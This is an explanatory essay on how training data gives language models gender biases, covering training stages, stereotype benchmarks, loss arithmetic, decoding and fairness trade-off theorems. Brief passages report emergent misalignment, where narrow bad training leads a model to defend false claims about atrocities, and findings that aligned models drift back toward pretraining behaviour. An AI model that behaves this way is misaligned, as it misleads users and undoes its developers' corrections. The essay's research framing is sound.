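# How training data shapes the values a language model expresses, and why bias is harder to remove than to reproduce

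## How language models are trained, and what it means for one to express values

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of human writing, from which it learns which words tend to follow which. The collection contains grammar, facts and working code, but also the stereotypes and hatreds of the people who wrote it, and a program that predicts their writing well will reproduce some of those too. Since about 2016, researchers have been measuring this effect, tracing it to particular text and trying to remove it, with mixed success. Much of the early work concerned gender, in particular the tendency to associate nurses with women and engineers with men.

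### Pretraining and the base model

A model works on pieces of text called tokens rather than on words. Before training begins, a small program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens. A common word such as "engineer" usually makes one token, a rare surname usually makes several, and punctuation marks get their own tokens. The sentence "The engineer stayed late because she had found a mistake" makes about ten tokens.

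A model's corpus is the text it trains on. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the complete training process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The Olmo 3 corpus contains 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. The institute released the data and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) along with the finished models. Most companies release neither the data nor the checkpoints, so the Olmo models are especially useful for investigating where a bias came from.

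In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each token in the corpus from the text before it. One sentence might begin "The engineer stayed late because she had". Given the words up to "because", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In this invented example, it gives 30% to "he", 10% to "she", 6% to "they", and the rest to thousands of others. Since the next word in the corpus is "she", the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, to make "she" more likely after those words. It then repeats the process for "had" and the tokens that follow. Nothing in this process marks a sentence as true, fair or fictional. A single sentence about a female engineer has little effect, because the probabilities depend on all the similar sentences in the corpus.

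This training produces a base model, which only continues text. It draws the next token according to the probabilities it has assigned, adds that token to the text and repeats. With the invented figures above, about three out of every four engineers it refers to as "he" or "she" will be men. If a user types a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper.

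Many developers now add a stage called midtraining before the base model is finished. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture, with a shrinking learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model), to improve skills such as mathematics. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total, and was followed by a short stage on long documents. The midtraining mixture includes instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. A modern base model therefore reflects more than the web, because it has already trained on text that looks like an assistant's.

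### Post-training

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For Olmo 3 it has three parts, and the engineer can follow us through them.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Developers collect prompts with good example answers, and the model trains to predict the answers. This is still next-token prediction, but on much more selective text. For example, one prompt might be "Write a sentence about an engineer who stays late", with an answer that happens to use "she".

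In preference training, each prompt has two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. If the chosen answer has "they" and the rejected one has "he", a common method called direct preference optimisation raises the probability of the "they" answer relative to the "he" answer. An older method first trains a separate reward model on the pairs, then trains the assistant to score well on it, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point.

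The last stage is reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3, this stage relies heavily on problems with checkable answers, where the model attempts some mathematics or code and a program tests the result. This training rarely involves choosing a pronoun for the engineer in our example.

These stages are small compared with pretraining. For the first two, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 procedure, using 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 preference pairs. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on the base model and nine on post-training, including some time trying out settings.

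### Associations and stances

"Expressed values" means whatever values appear in a model's output, regardless of what, if anything, the model holds inwardly. The term covers two things that are easy to confuse.

An association is a tendency to treat one word or trait as more likely near another. The 30% probability for "he" compared with 10% for "she" is an association between engineers and men. We can find it from the probabilities alone, without asking the model about gender.

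A stance is the position a model's answer takes on a question of value, such as "Should engineering firms reserve jobs for women?" A model's associations can conflict with its stances, because nothing in the training procedure forces them to match. For example, an assistant could warmly endorse women in engineering whenever it was asked and still write "he" in its stories about engineers.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, a study of how values move during post-training, give stances a formal treatment. They take a topic $T$, such as immigration, and a set of questions $X_T$ about it. The model, $\theta$, generates an answer $y$ to each question $x$. The answer has some probability of supporting the topic, staying neutral or opposing it. The model's value on the topic is the average of those probabilities:

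$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_T,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\right]_{s \in \{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's distribution over possible answers to $x$. The result is three numbers that add up to one. A model with (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) on immigration mostly gives answers that support it, often gives neutral ones and seldom gives answers that oppose it. The labels refer to the topic rather than the question, so a "yes" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as opposing immigration.

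To estimate the numbers, Bhatia and colleagues used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, and generated five answers to each. A second language model, GPT-4o, classified every answer, and they averaged its probabilities for the three labels. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and found 92% agreement. That seems accurate enough for tracking large shifts, but the values measured for one model still depend partly on how another model interprets its answers. Averaging can also give the same score to models that behave differently. A score of (0.5, 0, 0.5) could come from a model that argues strongly for one side in half its answers and for the other side in the rest, or from one whose answers are so muddled that GPT-4o can't tell which side they take.

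### Three standards of neutrality

"Gender-neutral model" sounds like one property, but researchers test for at least three.

Under the no-assumption standard, a model should not supply a gender where the text gives none. After "The engineer stayed late because", it should continue with "they", or with "he" and "she" equally often. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tests this by counting the pronouns 22 models use in completions about 40 occupations. Several of the older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, produced "she" in over 45% of completions for mostly female occupations and "he" in under 4%. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that some well-known tests offer only "he" and "she", while others add a neutral option. Without that option, the closest a model can get to assuming no gender is to use "he" and "she" equally often.

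The equal-treatment standard applies when the text does give a gender. If two job references differ only in "he" and "she", the model should judge the candidate the same way in both.

Another standard is labour statistics, under which the proportions of men and women among the model's engineers and nurses should match those in the real workforce. This standard is appealing because it rewards accuracy, but the labour market has inequities. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit that uses this standard, warns that matching the statistics is not necessarily fair and that departing from them is not automatically harmful.

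No model can meet the no-assumption and labour-statistics standards together, except for occupations that happen to be half female. Suppose the engineer is a software developer. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, women are 20.3% of software developers for 2025, so the occupation is about 80% male. Now have a model write 1,000 short stories about a developer whose gender the prompt leaves open:

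- To match the workforce, about 800 of the developers must be men and 200 women.
- To assume nothing, the model must write 500 of each, or else 1,000 developers who are "they".

If the model writes 500 stories with "he" and 500 with "she", it misses the workforce figure by 30 percentage points. If all 1,000 stories use "they", none gives a gender to compare with the workforce. A compromise would be 900 stories with "they", 80 with "he" and 20 with "she". The gendered stories would then match the workforce statistics, but the model would still assume a gender in 100 stories. More training data won't help, because the two standards require different numbers.

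Separating facts from guesses partly solves this problem. A model can answer "about 20%" when a user asks what share of developers are women, and still write "they" for a developer whose gender isn't given. But it then meets the labour-statistics standard only when it answers factual questions, and still fails it when it invents people.

The same text can look balanced or biased depending on the standard used to judge it. *How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compares the gender split in text with both an even split and US labour statistics. In its sample of Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, the gender split for healthcare support jobs is 0.01 away from even, where the maximum distance is 0.5. That is nearly perfect if the standard is an even split. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts women at 83.4% of healthcare support workers in 2025, so the text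 badly under-represents them compared with the actual workforce.

### How the stereotype benchmarks work

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Three benchmarks appear often in work on gender bias, and their scores don't all mean the same thing.

CrowS-Pairs consists of paired sentences by American crowdworkers. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, asked for one sentence about a historically disadvantaged group and a copy with only the group changed. They kept 1,508 pairs, 262 of them on gender. An invented pair in the same style:

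- "Her wiring diagram was full of mistakes."
- "His wiring diagram was full of mistakes."

The version with "Her" is the stereotyped one. The stereotype score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped version a higher probability. A score of 50% is neutral.

Studies differ in how they measure which sentence is likelier. Nangia and colleagues built the test for masked models, which fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides. They hide each shared word in turn ("wiring", "diagram" and so on) and add up the log-probabilities. They don't score "Her" or "His", so the result doesn't depend on which pronoun is more common. For models that predict the next token, researchers usually use a simpler rule and score the whole sentence. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a widely studied family of open models, compares the two sentences' perplexity, a measure of how poorly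 the model predicts each one. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares log-probability divided by length in bytes.

The two rules can give opposite results for the same pair. Suppose the rest of the sentence is 1.5 times as likely after "Her" as after "His", but "His" is three times as likely to open a sentence. The original rule counts the pair as stereotyped. Under the whole-sentence rule, the "His" version is twice as likely, so the pair counts as not stereotyped.

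A score of 60% on the 262 gender pairs means that the model gave the stereotyped version the higher probability in about 157 pairs and the other version the higher probability in about 105. It does not mean that 60% of the model's output is stereotyped. The score also doesn't measure the strength of the preference, since a pair counts the same whether the difference in probability is small or very large. A model could therefore score exactly 50% with strong stereotypes in half the pairs and strong reversals in the rest. Nangia and colleagues also look at the size of the differences, which should cluster near zero for an unbiased model. With only 262 pairs, chance alone can move a score by about six points either way.

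Even 50% is a less reliable baseline than it seems. Yahia and colleagues scored a model before any training and got 57% on the gender pairs of a revised CrowS-Pairs (46% over all categories). An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so dividing by length favours longer words. This may partly explain the 57%, since "she" and "woman" are longer than "he" and "man". A trained model's score of 60% on those pairs is ten points above the nominal neutral score, but only three above this model's untrained score.

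*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) keeps the group fixed and changes the description. One item completes "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" with "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) or "fish" (nonsense). The stereotype score is again the share of items where the model rates the stereotype as more likely than its opposite. A model that picks at random scores 50%, the same as an unbiased one, so the nonsense option is used to calculate a second number, the language-modelling score. This is the share of comparisons in which the model rates a meaningful option as more likely than the meaningless one. The combined score is the language-modelling score multiplied by min(*s*, 100 − *s*)/50, where *s* is the stereotype score. A model with 90 for language and 60 for stereotypes gets 72, an ideal model gets 100, and a random one gets 50.

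*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduces WinoBias, which tests whether a system can work out whom a pronoun refers to. It has 3,160 sentences that draw on 40 occupations. In half of them the right answer fits a gender stereotype, such as "she" referring to a nurse, and in the other half it goes against one, such as "she" referring to a developer. The score is the gap in accuracy between the two halves, so neutral is zero, not 50%. On the harder of two sentence types, one neural system of the time scored 76.0 on the stereotyped sentences and 49.4 on the others, a gap of 26.6 points. Some later papers, including CrowS-Pairs, convert WinoBias scores into a percentage with 50 as neutral, though.

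In WinoBias, the equal-treatment standard also conflicts with the labour-statistics one. Zhao and colleagues used figures in which 90% of nurses and 20% of developers were women. If a sentence mentions both a nurse and a developer and its other clues are weak, those figures alone give odds of nine to two that "she" refers to the nurse. A model that followed those odds would make more mistakes on sentences about female developers, and would therefore fail the test.

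## Why predicting text means learning its views

A model gets its best training score when its probabilities match the frequencies in its corpus. This is true whether those frequencies come from grammar, fact or prejudice. If the corpus refers to engineers as "he" four times out of five, the best-scoring model gives "he" a probability of 80 percent.

### The loss that training minimises

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences beginning "The engineer said that", of which 800 continue with "he" and 200 with "she". (The numbers are invented, and ignoring all other continuations keeps the arithmetic short.)

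Training minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For each sentence, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A word with a probability of 50% costs 1 bit, a word with 25% costs 2 bits, and a word with 100% costs nothing. If $p(w)$ is the share of sentences in which word $w$ comes next, and $q(w)$ is the model's probability for it, the average loss is

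$$L = -\sum_w p(w)\,\log_2 q(w)$$

For the engineer sentences, writing $q$ for the probability of "he", this becomes

$$L(q) = -0.8\log_2 q - 0.2\log_2(1-q)$$

| Model's probability for "he" | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.92 |
| 100% | infinite |

The minimum is at exactly 80%. This holds for any set of frequencies, because the loss splits into two parts:

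$$L = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the corpus, the unpredictability that no model can remove (0.72 bits here). $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus frequencies. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) derives the same result for whole corpora, weighting each context by how often it occurs.

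A model that started out neutral would come to favor "he". Each "he" sentence raises the model's score for "he" by an amount proportional to $1-q$, and each "she" sentence lowers it by an amount proportional to $q$. At 50%, the 800 "he" sentences push the score up by a total of 800 × 0.5 = 400 and the 200 "she" sentences push it down by 200 × 0.5 = 100, so the probability of "he" rises. At 80%, both totals are 160 and the probability stops rising.

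The loss also penalizes a model for dropping a rare view altogether. If one continuation in 1,000 is a slur, a model that gives it zero probability has an infinite loss when it appears. A model that gives it one in a million has a loss of about 20 bits on that sentence, compared with 10 for a model that has the frequency right. But averaged over all 1,000 sentences, the difference is under 0.01 bits, while staying neutral about the engineer raises the average loss by 0.28 bits. Training therefore pushes much harder towards a common association than towards a rare slur.

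### How generation can exaggerate the split

If the next word is "he" in 80% of similar passages in the corpus, a model that has learned the right probabilities and samples from them will also write "he" 80% of the time. However, developers often use other ways of choosing words. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word, so the model writes "he" every time, even though its probabilities have not changed.

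Temperature, $T$, is a milder adjustment that raises the odds between two words to the power $1/T$. A temperature of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while 0.5 squares them, so four to one becomes sixteen to one and "he" appears in about 94% of sentences. Another common setting keeps only the most likely words, adding them until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 90%. It keeps both pronouns at an 80/20 split but removes "she" at 92/8.

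Developers have good reason to make these adjustments. In Aboulalaâ's example, a model that samples without adjustment has a 3% chance of picking an implausible word at each step. Over 500 tokens, it will almost certainly pick at least one, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that mistake.

The effect in real text can be smaller than in the engineer example. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had the assistant model Qwen2.5 write stories about people in 60 occupations. Greedy decoding raised the share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%. The arithmetic predicts an increase, because women were already the majority. But the average can hide larger shifts within occupations, because greedy decoding should push each occupation towards the gender already more common in its stories, and shifts in opposite directions partly cancel.

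Che and colleagues found much larger effects in diffusion language models, a newer type that starts with a page of blanks and fills it in over several steps. One of these, LLaDA, draws a word for every blank and keeps the draws with the highest probability, so it often discards less likely words. For a story about a manager, the model put 66% of its probability on a woman, but only 21% of the finished stories had one. Discarding less likely words can't explain this reversal by itself. The order in which the model fills the blanks also shifts the stories towards men, because the words it fixes first tend to suit a male character. On prompts where the model's own probabilities were close to even, filling in four words at a time instead of one raised the share of men from 55% to 80%.

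Earlier studies disagree about greedy decoding. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) reports disproportionately high bias ratios for GPT-2 under greedy decoding, though from only one text per prompt. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) reports lower bias from greedy decoding than from sampling on several measures. This may be partly because greedy decoding and low temperatures favor whatever is already most likely. At a temperature of 0.5, an 80% association rises to 94%, but an insult with a 10% chance falls to about 1%. For the same model, a test that counts pronouns could then show more bias while a test that counts insults shows less. Thaler and colleagues tested for amplification under four settings, including one that leaves the probabilities unchanged, to separate the effect of the model from that of the decoding method.

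### Many authors in one model

The 1,000 engineer sentences had many authors. A corpus contains trade magazines, sermons, misogynist forums, and novels with bigoted villains, and a model predicts all of them better if it can tell them apart. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. A model that works out who is speaking can therefore predict the next word more easily.

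Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write this as a formula:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\; p(z \mid c)\; dz$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, $u$ is what comes next, and $z$ is the speaker's unstated condition, including beliefs, goals and mood. The formula averages what each possible speaker would write next, weighted by how likely that speaker is given the text so far.

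Suppose that 5% of the authors who write about women engineers are hostile. These authors follow "Women engineers are" with an insult 40% of the time, and everyone else does so 0.5% of the time. With no other context, the chance of an insult is 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.005, or about 2.5%. If the text before it includes a sentence that hostile authors write 50 times as often as the others, the odds that the author is hostile rise from 1:19 to 50:19, a probability of about 72%, and the chance of an insult rises to 29%. The model's parameters are the same in both cases. It has learned the insult as something that certain people write in certain contexts. Predicting what their critics write also requires that knowledge, since a historian of sexism has to quote sexists.

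*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles with no author labels. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. Andreas could also control the type, and starting the network in the average state for the first type produced that type's statements 89% of the time. The network could imitate each type of author, but as a whole it did not represent one consistent set of beliefs. Real authors are much harder to tell apart, and Andreas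 notes that real models do not infer them so cleanly.

A model that has captured how people write should predict human replies about as well as its own. Using real conversations, Kang and colleagues found that their base models came close to this. The assistants built from those models predicted their own replies very well and human replies much less well, which suggests that the mixture describes base models better than finished assistants.

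The formula doesn't specify which voice a model uses when the context contains little information about the speaker. A base model produces a blend, weighted by how common each kind of speaker is in similar text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) partly answer the question for assistants in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three models play 275 characters and compared the models' internal activity. The activity differed mainly along a dimension that ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, with the default assistant at the consultants' end. Base models already have this dimension, and pushing a model along it brings out helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. *Alignment Pretraining* shows through experiments that text about AI systems also influences the default voice.

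A model whose default voice resembles a consultant's should rarely insult women engineers, because consultants rarely do so in print. It may still call an engineer "he" four times out of five if professional writing does. Giving the model a polite voice removes the views that only hostile writers express, but it leaves the associations that polite and hostile writers share.

### How associations reach cases the corpus never mentions

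Because a neural network treats similar contexts similarly, it can make predictions about a job that is missing from the corpus, which a table of word counts could not do. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) explains this with a tiny corpus in which "teams" follows both "three" and "four", while "groups" follows only "four". To predict "teams" after both words, the network has to represent "three" and "four" by nearby vectors (lists of numbers). It then gives "three groups" a reasonable probability, even though that phrase is not in the corpus.

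The same thing happens with pronouns. A model summarises the text so far as a vector $h$, and each word $v$ in its vocabulary has a vector $u_v$. The word's score is the inner product of the two, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. The odds between the pronouns are therefore

$$\frac{q(\text{he})}{q(\text{she})} = e^{\,h\cdot(u_{\text{he}}-u_{\text{she}})}$$

Suppose "tidal-turbine engineer" never occurs in the corpus. Its context vector will probably still be close to those of other engineers, because the words in the title are familiar and the surrounding sentences are similar. If so, the odds of "he" will also be close to four to one, and the model will usually call tidal-turbine engineers "he" despite having no examples of them. Developers can't simply switch this mechanism off, because it also lets the model write sensible sentences about tidal turbines.

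A model trained to express one view can also pick up other views common among people who hold it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses a model that, after training to use archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states. Someone who used those names probably lived in the nineteenth century, when the country had 38 states. By the same reasoning, training a model to express one old-fashioned opinion about women could make it more likely to express others.

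### What the argument assumes

The 80% result assumes a perfect fit, and real models only approximate one. Aboulalaâ points out that the network may be unable to represent the true distribution, and that training may not reach the best available parameters. Kang and colleagues claim a match only in the ideal case of representative data and complete training. A poor fit could make a bias larger or smaller. For example, if the corpus seldom mentions a mostly female engineering speciality, the model might give its members the pronouns it uses for engineers in general.

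Still, real training roughly follows the argument. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Yahia and colleagues found that stereotype scores rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was acquiring basic language ability. They also measured how strongly each test item's stereotyped words are associated in the corpus. Before training, these associations were unrelated to the model's preferences. From step 2,000 onwards, the model tended to favour the stereotype more on items with stronger associations. This correlation fits the argument, but it doesn't establish that the model's probabilities equal the corpus frequencies.

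A model that fit its training data perfectly would still be fitted to text rather than to the world. As Aboulalaâ puts it, no term in the training objective refers to the world, and high probability means "typical, not correct". People also choose what to write down. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) describes this reporting bias as a tendency to leave out the obvious, and found that text mentions an object's colour less often when the object has only one typical colour. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) asked large models such as PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of things and concluded that very large models can overcome certain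 types of reporting bias.

Selective reporting can distort figures on gender in either direction. Writers probably specify "female engineer" more readily than "male engineer", so counting those phrases would overstate the number of women. Dolma's text on healthcare support jobs, by contrast, understates the share of women. Text still contains much information about who does which job. Che and colleagues ranked 60 occupations by the probability that two diffusion models assigned to a woman, and compared the ranking with US labour statistics. The correlations were 0.80 and 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order. A model can therefore rank occupations roughly correctly even when its proportions are badly wrong.

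The argument also doesn't show that a model endorses what it has learned to predict. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for a difference between saying and endorsing by having models play historical figures. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones, where a score of 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 on 300 answers in a figure's voice, the model spoke convincingly in character. But the scores of false claims the figure would have believed rose by only 0.05, and the model stood by those claims in 14% of challenges.

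Sturgeon and colleagues found a larger internal change with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The probe's score for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. The probe may be detecting how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than anything like belief, and the experiment tested facts rather than values. Still, the results suggest that two models can repeat the same claim while their internal processing is quite different.

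### Simulated speakers, or dispositions of the model's own

Researchers disagree about how to describe what a model has learned. One view is that it simulates speakers. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising performer. The model maintains a distribution over the characters that fit what has been said so far, and this distribution narrows as the conversation continues. On this view, the question "What does the model think of women engineers?" has no answer until the context indicates who is speaking.

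*Utility Engineering* (2025) takes the opposing view, that models develop value systems of their own. It tests whether a model's choices between outcomes are coherent. An incoherent model might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such cycles became rarer as models grew, and fell below 1% in the largest. This is good evidence that the models' preferences are consistent, but a model that always played the same character would also have consistent preferences.

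A better test is whether a preference persists when the model writes someone else's words. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's task, with heads for a harmless probability problem and tails for a plan to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply to it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

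In a similar test using fiction, *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models play characters from 40 stories. At 3,846 decision points, it compared each character's action with what the model did with the character's personality removed. In about one choice in six, the model followed its cautious default where the character would have pushed harder.

These results are evidence against pure simulation, at least for assistants, but they don't show a value system independent of every character, since the assistant's own personality could be affecting the other roles. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) takes a middle position, attributing stable beliefs and values to recurring personas such as the helpful assistant. The base model's even split on the coin flip suggests that this particular preference came from post-training. That evidence also suggests that pretraining alone produces something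 closer to a simulator, and the frequencies in its corpus are enough to explain the pronouns it gives an engineer.

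## Why removing a bias is harder than reproducing it

If a training corpus uses "he" for four engineers out of five, training copies that split into the model without anyone having to choose it. To remove the split, a developer must decide what should replace it, then make the change without damaging whatever else the model knows about men and women. Several separate arguments suggest that removal is harder, and they differ a lot in strength.

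### Someone has to choose the target

A model can reproduce a bias by matching the frequencies in its corpus, but removing the bias requires choosing a different target, and the three standards of neutrality give different ones. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) give the example of search results for "CEO", which could show men and women equally often or match the proportions among CEOs where the user lives. They argue that the choice is harder for a general-purpose model because it serves many populations and uses, whose requirements differ. For example, the right pronouns for a short story may be wrong for a summary of labour statistics.

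Developers can also adopt a target without noticing. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. More than half don't specify whether a model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. A developer who tunes a model to do well on these tests has chosen equal treatment everywhere, even where it gives wrong answers.

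This argument is sound, but it is more about people than models. For a narrow task, such as sorting job applications, a developer can pick a standard and defend it, though the technical difficulties would remain.

### What neutrality costs in bits

In the engineer example, where the corpus is split 80/20, a model that gives each pronoun a 50% probability has an average loss 0.28 bits per sentence higher than that of a model that matches the corpus. The difference would be only 0.03 bits for a 60/40 split, but 0.71 bits for 95/5, so training penalizes neutrality most where the association is strongest.

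Neutrality raises a model's loss only at pronouns whose gender the text has left open. If one in every 500 tokens is such a pronoun, the average loss rises by less than 0.0006 bits per token, which a developer would hardly notice. A neutral model can therefore predict text almost as well overall. But every batch of skewed text still pushes its predictions for those pronouns back towards 80/20, even though they barely affect the average.

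Ordinary pretraining on skewed text won't produce a neutral model by itself. A developer has a better chance of producing one by changing the text or adding later training, since the skewed text pulls on the model only while the model trains on it. But the effects of later training may not last. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that further fine-tuning tends to move an aligned model back towards its pretraining behaviour, especially if the model or its pretraining corpus is large. The paper's theorem explaining this relies on strong simplifying assumptions, so the experiments are better evidence.

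### Theorems about fairness and accuracy

Researchers have proved that a similar price exists for programs that make decisions. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, consider a program that predicts a yes-or-no outcome for people in two groups. The outcome might be whether the subject of a biography is a nurse. They require demographic parity, which means that the program must answer "yes" equally often for both groups. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the true shares of nurses in the two groups (the base rates), the program's error rates satisfy

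$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 \;\ge\; |p_0 - p_1|$$

To prove this, suppose the program answers "yes" for the same share $r$ of each group. If the correct answer is "yes" for a share $p_0$ of the first group and $p_1$ of the second, the program must be wrong about at least $|p_0 - r|$ of the first group and $|p_1 - r|$ of the second. Whatever $r$ is, these two minimums add up to at least $|p_0 - p_1|$.

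For example, suppose that 30% of the women and 5% of the men in a set of biographies are nurses. If a program must label the same share of each group as nurses, its error rates for women and men must add up to at least 25 percentage points, even if the biographies make everyone's job obvious. The program could label 17.5% of each group as nurses, but it would miss some female nurses (12.5% of all the women) and wrongly label some men as nurses (12.5% of all the men).

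The theorem has two limits. It counts errors against the recorded outcome, so if the record reflects past discrimination, some of the "errors" may be corrections. If the base rates are equal, the bound is zero and the theorem implies no loss of accuracy. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) proves a similar result for programs that predict a number. That bound is also zero if the outcome is independent of the group.

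Fairness criteria can also conflict with one another. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) describes a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. Both findings could be correct, because when the groups reoffend at different overall rates, no imperfect score can have both the same reoffending rate at each score and the same error rates in both groups.

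The nurse example shows why. Suppose that a new program, free of the parity requirement, finds 80% of the nurses in each group, and that 80% of the people it labels as nurses really are nurses:

| | 1,000 women | 1,000 men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 300 | 50 |
| Nurses it labels correctly | 240 | 40 |
| Others it wrongly labels as nurses | 60 of 700 (8.6%) | 10 of 950 (1.1%) |

The program is equally good at finding male and female nurses, and its labels are equally reliable for both. But a woman who isn't a nurse is about eight times as likely as a man who isn't one to get the wrong label. The general relation, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived, is

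$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, PPV is the share of "yes" labels that are right, FNR is the share of nurses the program misses, and FPR is the share of non-nurses it labels "yes". If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ unless all the program's "yes" labels are right or it finds no nurses.

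Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, reply that exact equality is unnecessary. They calculated which combinations of error rates are possible when a small difference between groups is acceptable, and tested this on five real datasets. With moderate differences in base rates, many models met all three criteria approximately. But Anthis and colleagues write that such criteria can't be met together in real settings, even approximately. The answer depends heavily on how large a difference is acceptable. The program in the table passes if the limit is ten percentage points, which Bell and colleagues think may be satisfactory in some contexts, but its eightfold ratio still looks bad.

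Matsui Smola and Smola also prove, more generally, that if the data for two groups differ at all, a program that passes any finite list of fairness tests will still fail some other test. No set of bias benchmarks can therefore certify a model as neutral. However, the theorem guarantees only that such a test exists, and the difference it detects could be tiny or harmless. They also show that approximate fairness is achievable, with a trade-off that grows with the difference in base rates.

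All these theorems are about programs with one defined outcome, such as "nurse" or "will reoffend". A language model writing a story has no correct answer to be measured against, so the theorems apply most directly when someone uses the model to classify or rank people.

### Gender shows up in many clues

The gender of a text's subject is often easy to guess even after names and pronouns are deleted. Suppose a biography contains two clues, each three times as common in women's biographies as in men's. If the odds start out even, the first clue makes them 3 to 1 that the subject is a woman, and the second makes them 9 to 1, or 90%. A third such clue would make them 27 to 1, or 96%. This calculation assumes that the clues are independent once gender is known, but real clues overlap (a biography that mentions a husband is more likely to mention children), so the true figures would be less extreme.

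Clues to a person's gender are easy to find in text. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) lists the words that best predict gender in online biographies, including "husband", "children" and "families" for women and "chief", "software" and "sports" for men. Some words predict gender even within a single occupation, such as "midwife" for female nurses and "emergency" for male ones.

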